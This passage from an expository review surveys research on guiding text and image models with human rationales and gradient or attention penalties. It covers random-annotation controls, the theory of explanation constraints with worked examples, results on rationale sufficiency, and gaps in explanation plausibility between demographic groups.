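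Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which people edit a text to change its meaning, for example by changing "a big dog" to "a small dog". A model is consistent on a text if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly. On film reviews, guiding gradients with the absolute error raised consistency from 73.9% to 81.5%. On sentence pairs, it raised accuracy on the edited versions from 43.7% to 52.0%, but consistency only from 16.8% to 17.5%. Because consistency rose so little, the sentence-pair models had probably not become much better at noticing the words that changed the answer.

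### How many rationales the method needs

If rationales teach a model which words matter, more rationales should help more. Joshi and colleagues tested this on sentiment by marking only part of the training data. They chose sentences at random, by the ordinary model's confidence, or by its importance scores. The most successful rule chose the sentences whose top-ranked words had the lowest average scores. Averaging the accuracies on the three out-of-domain sets gives:

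| Sentences with rationales | Chosen at random | Chosen by low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| 5% | 92.4 | 94.4 |
| 15% | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| 50% | 90.6 | 92.3 |
| 100% | 94.0 | 94.0 |

Marking 5% of the sentences worked better than marking 15% or 50%, and with the better selection rule it worked as well as marking all of them. Joshi and colleagues call this counterintuitive. Marking the half of the sentences on which the model was least confident worked worst, averaging 77.7% with very unstable runs. On the artificial sentences that test single abilities, only marking every sentence improved on ordinary training.

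Joshi and colleagues also compared how long it takes to collect rationales and labels. Crowd workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a sentence, 110 seconds to mark the rationale when they already knew the label, and 263 seconds to do both. The researchers estimate that, starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, marking 16 rationales (30 minutes) gave about the same accuracy as labelling 615 new sentences (24 hours).

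A model seems unlikely to learn much about sentiment from 16 rationales. On the contrast sets, consistency was 71.8% with no rationales, 73.8% with five and 73.4% with 783. These differences are well within the variation between runs. The published results for 24 and 48 hours of marking have identical values and standard deviations, so they may not be separate measurements. Two days of labelling raised consistency to 77.1%, and two days of collecting both labels and rationales raised it to 78.7%.

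A benefit that hardly depends on the number of rationales might not come from the rationales. The extra loss makes it harder for the model to fit its training labels, which can improve accuracy on new data whichever words the loss favours. To rule this out, a researcher would train another model with randomly chosen words in place of the rationales. Joshi and colleagues don't include such a model in their main experiments.

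### Random annotations

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this control on models that answer questions about images. They studied HINT and SCR, two methods that use people's marks to decide which regions of the image should have large gradients. Both methods score a region by the plain sum of its gradient. HINT trains these scores to follow the human ranking. SCR penalises the model when an unimportant region scores higher than an important one for the right answer. It also penalises the model when the top region for the right answer has a higher score for a wrong answer.

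The test set, VQA-CPv2, has different common answers from its training set, so a model that guesses from the question alone does badly. Shrestha and colleagues trained each method with the human marks, with inverted marks that favoured the irrelevant regions, and with random ones. The last two columns show accuracy on VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same:

| Marks used in training | VQA-CPv2, HINT | VQA-CPv2, SCR | VQAv2, HINT | VQAv2, SCR |
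|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, new each epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Random marks worked as well as human ones on VQA-CPv2, even when they changed every epoch. The models trained on different marks were right and wrong on mostly the same questions, with an overlap of about 90% or more. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the models fitting the training set less closely. Accuracy on that set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%.

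Forgetting can help when the common answers differ between training and test data. Suppose 80% of the answers to one kind of question are "yes" in training but only 20% are at test time. A model that always answers "yes" would then have a test accuracy of 20%. If training disrupts this habit so much that the model guesses "yes" or "no" at random, its test accuracy rises to 50%, although it has learned nothing about the images. On data where "yes" stays common, the same change would lower accuracy, as it did on VQAv2.

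To confirm the explanation, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the human marks with a loss that trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CPv2. Training on the human marks did make models better at giving their highest importance score to a relevant region, but this happened for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

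Reich and Schultz (2024) partly defend such methods in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*. A visual question answering (VQA) model receives an image as numerical features, which often don't contain the object that people marked. The loss then trains the model to use information missing from its input, and the test has the same defect. When Reich and Schultz corrected both problems, the methods became much more effective. Text classifiers rarely have this problem because they receive the marked words themselves, unless the software cuts off the end of a long text.

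### When the right annotations do help

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, took up the challenge and found gains on image questions that disappeared with random marks. Their loss combines several requirements:

$$L = \lambda_1 \ell + \lambda_2\, \ell\big(f(x_e), y\big) + \lambda_3\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, f(x_u)\big) + \lambda_4 L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_5 \|a_u\|_1$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual task loss, $x_e$ contains only the regions people marked as important, and $x_u$ contains only the others. The second term asks for the right answer from the important regions alone. The third asks for an undecided prediction from the unimportant ones, by comparing it with the uniform distribution $U$. The last two terms guide the importance scores $a$: one aligns them with the human marks, and the other pulls the scores of unimportant regions, $a_u$, towards zero. (As printed, the alignment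 term is the cosine similarity itself, which minimisation would reduce, so the code presumably reverses the sign.)

On one dataset, CLEVR-XAI, the method improved out-of-domain accuracy by up to 4.7 points over earlier methods and over models trained without the marks. The plain gradient worked better as a guided score than a method related to integrated gradients or any of the scores that remove regions one at a time or in groups. This is encouraging for gradient penalties, but the accuracy gain is for the full combination of terms, two of which train the model directly on altered images and need no importance score.

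Ying and colleagues also found that individual predictions were more accurate when their explanations agreed with people and were faithful to the model, but not when they agreed with people without being faithful. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making an explanation plausible would correct a prediction. It fits the results of Ferreira and colleagues, whose guided attention became more plausible while the model kept using mostly the same words.

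Ying and colleagues tested several such measures, including accuracy on the important regions alone and stability when unimportant regions change. None predicted a model's out-of-domain accuracy better than ordinary in-domain accuracy did.

### What a true constraint saves

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) provides a theory of why correct annotations could help. It describes an explanation as a function $g(h, x)$ of a model $h$ and an input $x$, and gives each input a set $C(x)$ of permitted explanations. The model satisfies the constraints on a sample $S_E$ if

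$$g(h, x) \in C(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in S_E$$

For a gradient penalty, $g$ is the input gradient, and $C(x)$ might require that gradient to be zero on the marked words. The constraint rules out some models before training has used any labels. Fewer labels are then needed to find a good model among the rest, provided the constraint hasn't ruled out the good ones.

A small class of linear models shows the saving. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 words a weight of +1 or −1, which makes $2^{100}$ possible models. If one of them is always right, a standard result says that

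$$N \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

labelled texts are enough. Here $|H|$ is the number of models, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$, any model that fits all the texts has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, that is about 1,450 texts. The gradient for each word is its weight, so if people correctly mark the signs of 50 words, only $2^{50}$ models remain and about 750 texts are enough.

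Linear regression shows what happens when the constraint is wrong. Let the output be a weighted sum of $D$ uncorrelated features, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If a constraint sets the gradients of $k$ marked features to zero, the expected squared error beyond the noise changes as follows:

$$\frac{\sigma^2 D}{N} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{\sigma^2 (D-k)}{N} + \sum_{j \text{ marked}} w_j^2$$

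where $w_j$ are the true weights. Take 1,000 features, 900 of them marked as irrelevant, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 10,000 labelled texts. If the marks are right, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If the squared weights of the marked features in fact add up to 0.05, it falls only to 0.06. With 20,000 texts, the constraint does harm, because the error is 0.05 without it and 0.055 with it. A slightly wrong rationale can therefore help when labels are scarce and hurt when they are plentiful.

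The savings can be larger out of domain. If feature $j$ has variance $v_j$ in the training data and mean square $v'_j$ in the new data, the error without a constraint becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{v'_j}{v_j}$$

For a rare word, the ratio is roughly how many times as common the word is in the new texts as in the training texts. If the 900 irrelevant words become five times as common, the error with 10,000 training texts rises from 0.1 to 0.46, but with the correct constraint it stays at 0.01. A correct constraint could therefore produce the pattern that Joshi and colleagues report for reviews, with little gain on the training source and a larger gain on other sources.

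A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so constraining it at one marked text constrains it everywhere. A deep network can satisfy the constraint at every marked text and still depend on the forbidden word, as the saturated tanh unit did, so the constraint may rule out far fewer models than it does in the linear case. The theory also covers only how well the constraints are satisfied on average over inputs like those in the sample, so it gives no guarantee for a new domain.

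### Rationales that models can use

Whether the constraint is true depends on the rationales. Carton and colleagues tested theirs by showing an ordinary BERT classifier only the words people had marked. They used MultiRC (questions about short passages), FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) and e-SNLI. They then trained models in which one BERT network extracts a rationale and another makes the prediction from it. The extra loss acts on the extractor's output, so these experiments don't test a gradient penalty. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

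| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, human rationale only | Extractor with the usual loss | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

The rationales helped BERT only on MultiRC. About 26% of the rationales there led to a wrong answer, and BERT had answered 27% of those questions correctly from the full text, so the rationales changed about 7% of all answers from right to wrong. They corrected about 13%.

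The figure for e-SNLI is low partly because the model was trained on full sentences, and a few isolated words are unlike that training data. When Carton and colleagues also trained BERT on rationales, its accuracy from e-SNLI rationales alone was nearly 100%. That is probably too high, because the annotators received different instructions for each label, so the choice of marked words can reveal the label regardless of what the words mean.

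On MultiRC, removing words from the human rationales did much more harm than adding the same number of irrelevant words. The rationales kept their advantage over the full text until about 40% of their words were gone. On the other two datasets, they needed more than 90% of their words to keep it. Carton and colleagues therefore weighted marked words more heavily than unmarked ones in the extractor's loss. They also selected whole sentences instead of single words, and let the predictor see the full text with the extracted words tagged. All three changes raised accuracy on MultiRC.

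The best variant on each dataset beat ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and a non-significant 0.4 on e-SNLI. Each was chosen from many variants, 72 for MultiRC and FEVER and 36 for e-SNLI, which biases the comparison with a single baseline in its favour. An analysis across all the variants gives stronger evidence of a benefit on MultiRC. Ignoring the rationales that led BERT to a wrong answer made no clear difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on FEVER and e-SNLI.

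On e-SNLI, ordinary BERT reached an accuracy of 89.7%, while the ordinary BigBird of Joshi and colleagues had an F1 of only 76.2%. Accuracy and F1 aren't identical measures, but the 13-point gap suggests that BigBird hadn't learned the task as well as it could have. An extra loss may help such a model more than a fully trained one.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested whether informative rationales are the ones that help in training. The study measured the sufficiency of human rationales, then trained models with an extra loss on attention, again not on gradients. It covered six kinds of classification data and four models with 110 to 160 million parameters, including two decoder-only language models. It measured the benefit as the guided model's F1 divided by the ordinary model's, so a ratio above 1 means the rationales helped.

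Rationales that were sufficient for a confident prediction did not reliably improve classification. They were also not easier for a model to identify when it learned to label each word as part of the rationale or not. The gains varied by task and model. BERT benefited when the test data came from a different domain. One of the datasets used to test this has different topics in training and testing, and the task is to decide whether a sentence contains an argument.

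These results weaken Carton and colleagues' suggestion that showing a model only the rationales can predict their benefit. Their prediction was right for MultiRC and FEVER, but two datasets are too few to establish a rule. The 2025 study instead interprets sufficiency as a measure of how much the rest of the text affects a prediction. If a model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text, the other words must be lowering its confidence.

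### Rationales and demographic groups

An average improvement can hide differences between groups of people. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, studied posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The data also included marked words and the group each post was about. They measured how well importance scores agreed with the marked words for each group, and defined the gap as the largest difference in agreement between any two groups.

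Their extra loss doesn't act on those scores. It trains a separate output of the network to predict whether each word belongs to the rationale, and integrated gradients and SHAP serve only to evaluate the result. A further loss, the adversarial one, discourages the network from encoding which group a post is about. These are the results for RoBERTa, with agreement and the gap measured by integrated gradients:

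| Extra loss | Accuracy | Agreement with rationales | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Rationale | 0.756 | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Adversarial | 0.759 | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| Both | 0.763 | 0.59 | 0.030 |

Rationale training improved agreement but hardly narrowed the gap between groups; the adversarial loss closed most of it. A smaller gap means that the explanations look about equally plausible for every group, but the model may still treat the groups unequally.

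The accuracy gains are doubtful. Ordinary RoBERTa has an accuracy of 0.748 in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.692 in another, so the full method's advantage is either 1.5 or 7.0 points. The test posts also come from the same collection as the training posts, so the results don't measure accuracy on posts from new sources.

### The size of the models

Experiments that guide gradients in text models have mostly used small convolutional networks and encoders of about BERT's size, such as BigBird-Base, which Joshi and colleagues used. Attention losses have been easier to apply to larger models. According to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Xie and others applied one in 2024 to Llama-2-7b, which is more than 60 times the size of BERT-base, but they aimed to produce better explanations. Other researchers improved Mistral-7B by adding importance scores to its prompt, which needs no gradient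 penalty.

The benefits seen in small encoders may not carry over to much larger models. In the regression example, a true constraint removes an amount of error inversely proportional to the number of labelled texts. If pretraining has already taught a large model which words matter for a task, rationales may add little. The benefit of guiding attention varied even among models of similar size.
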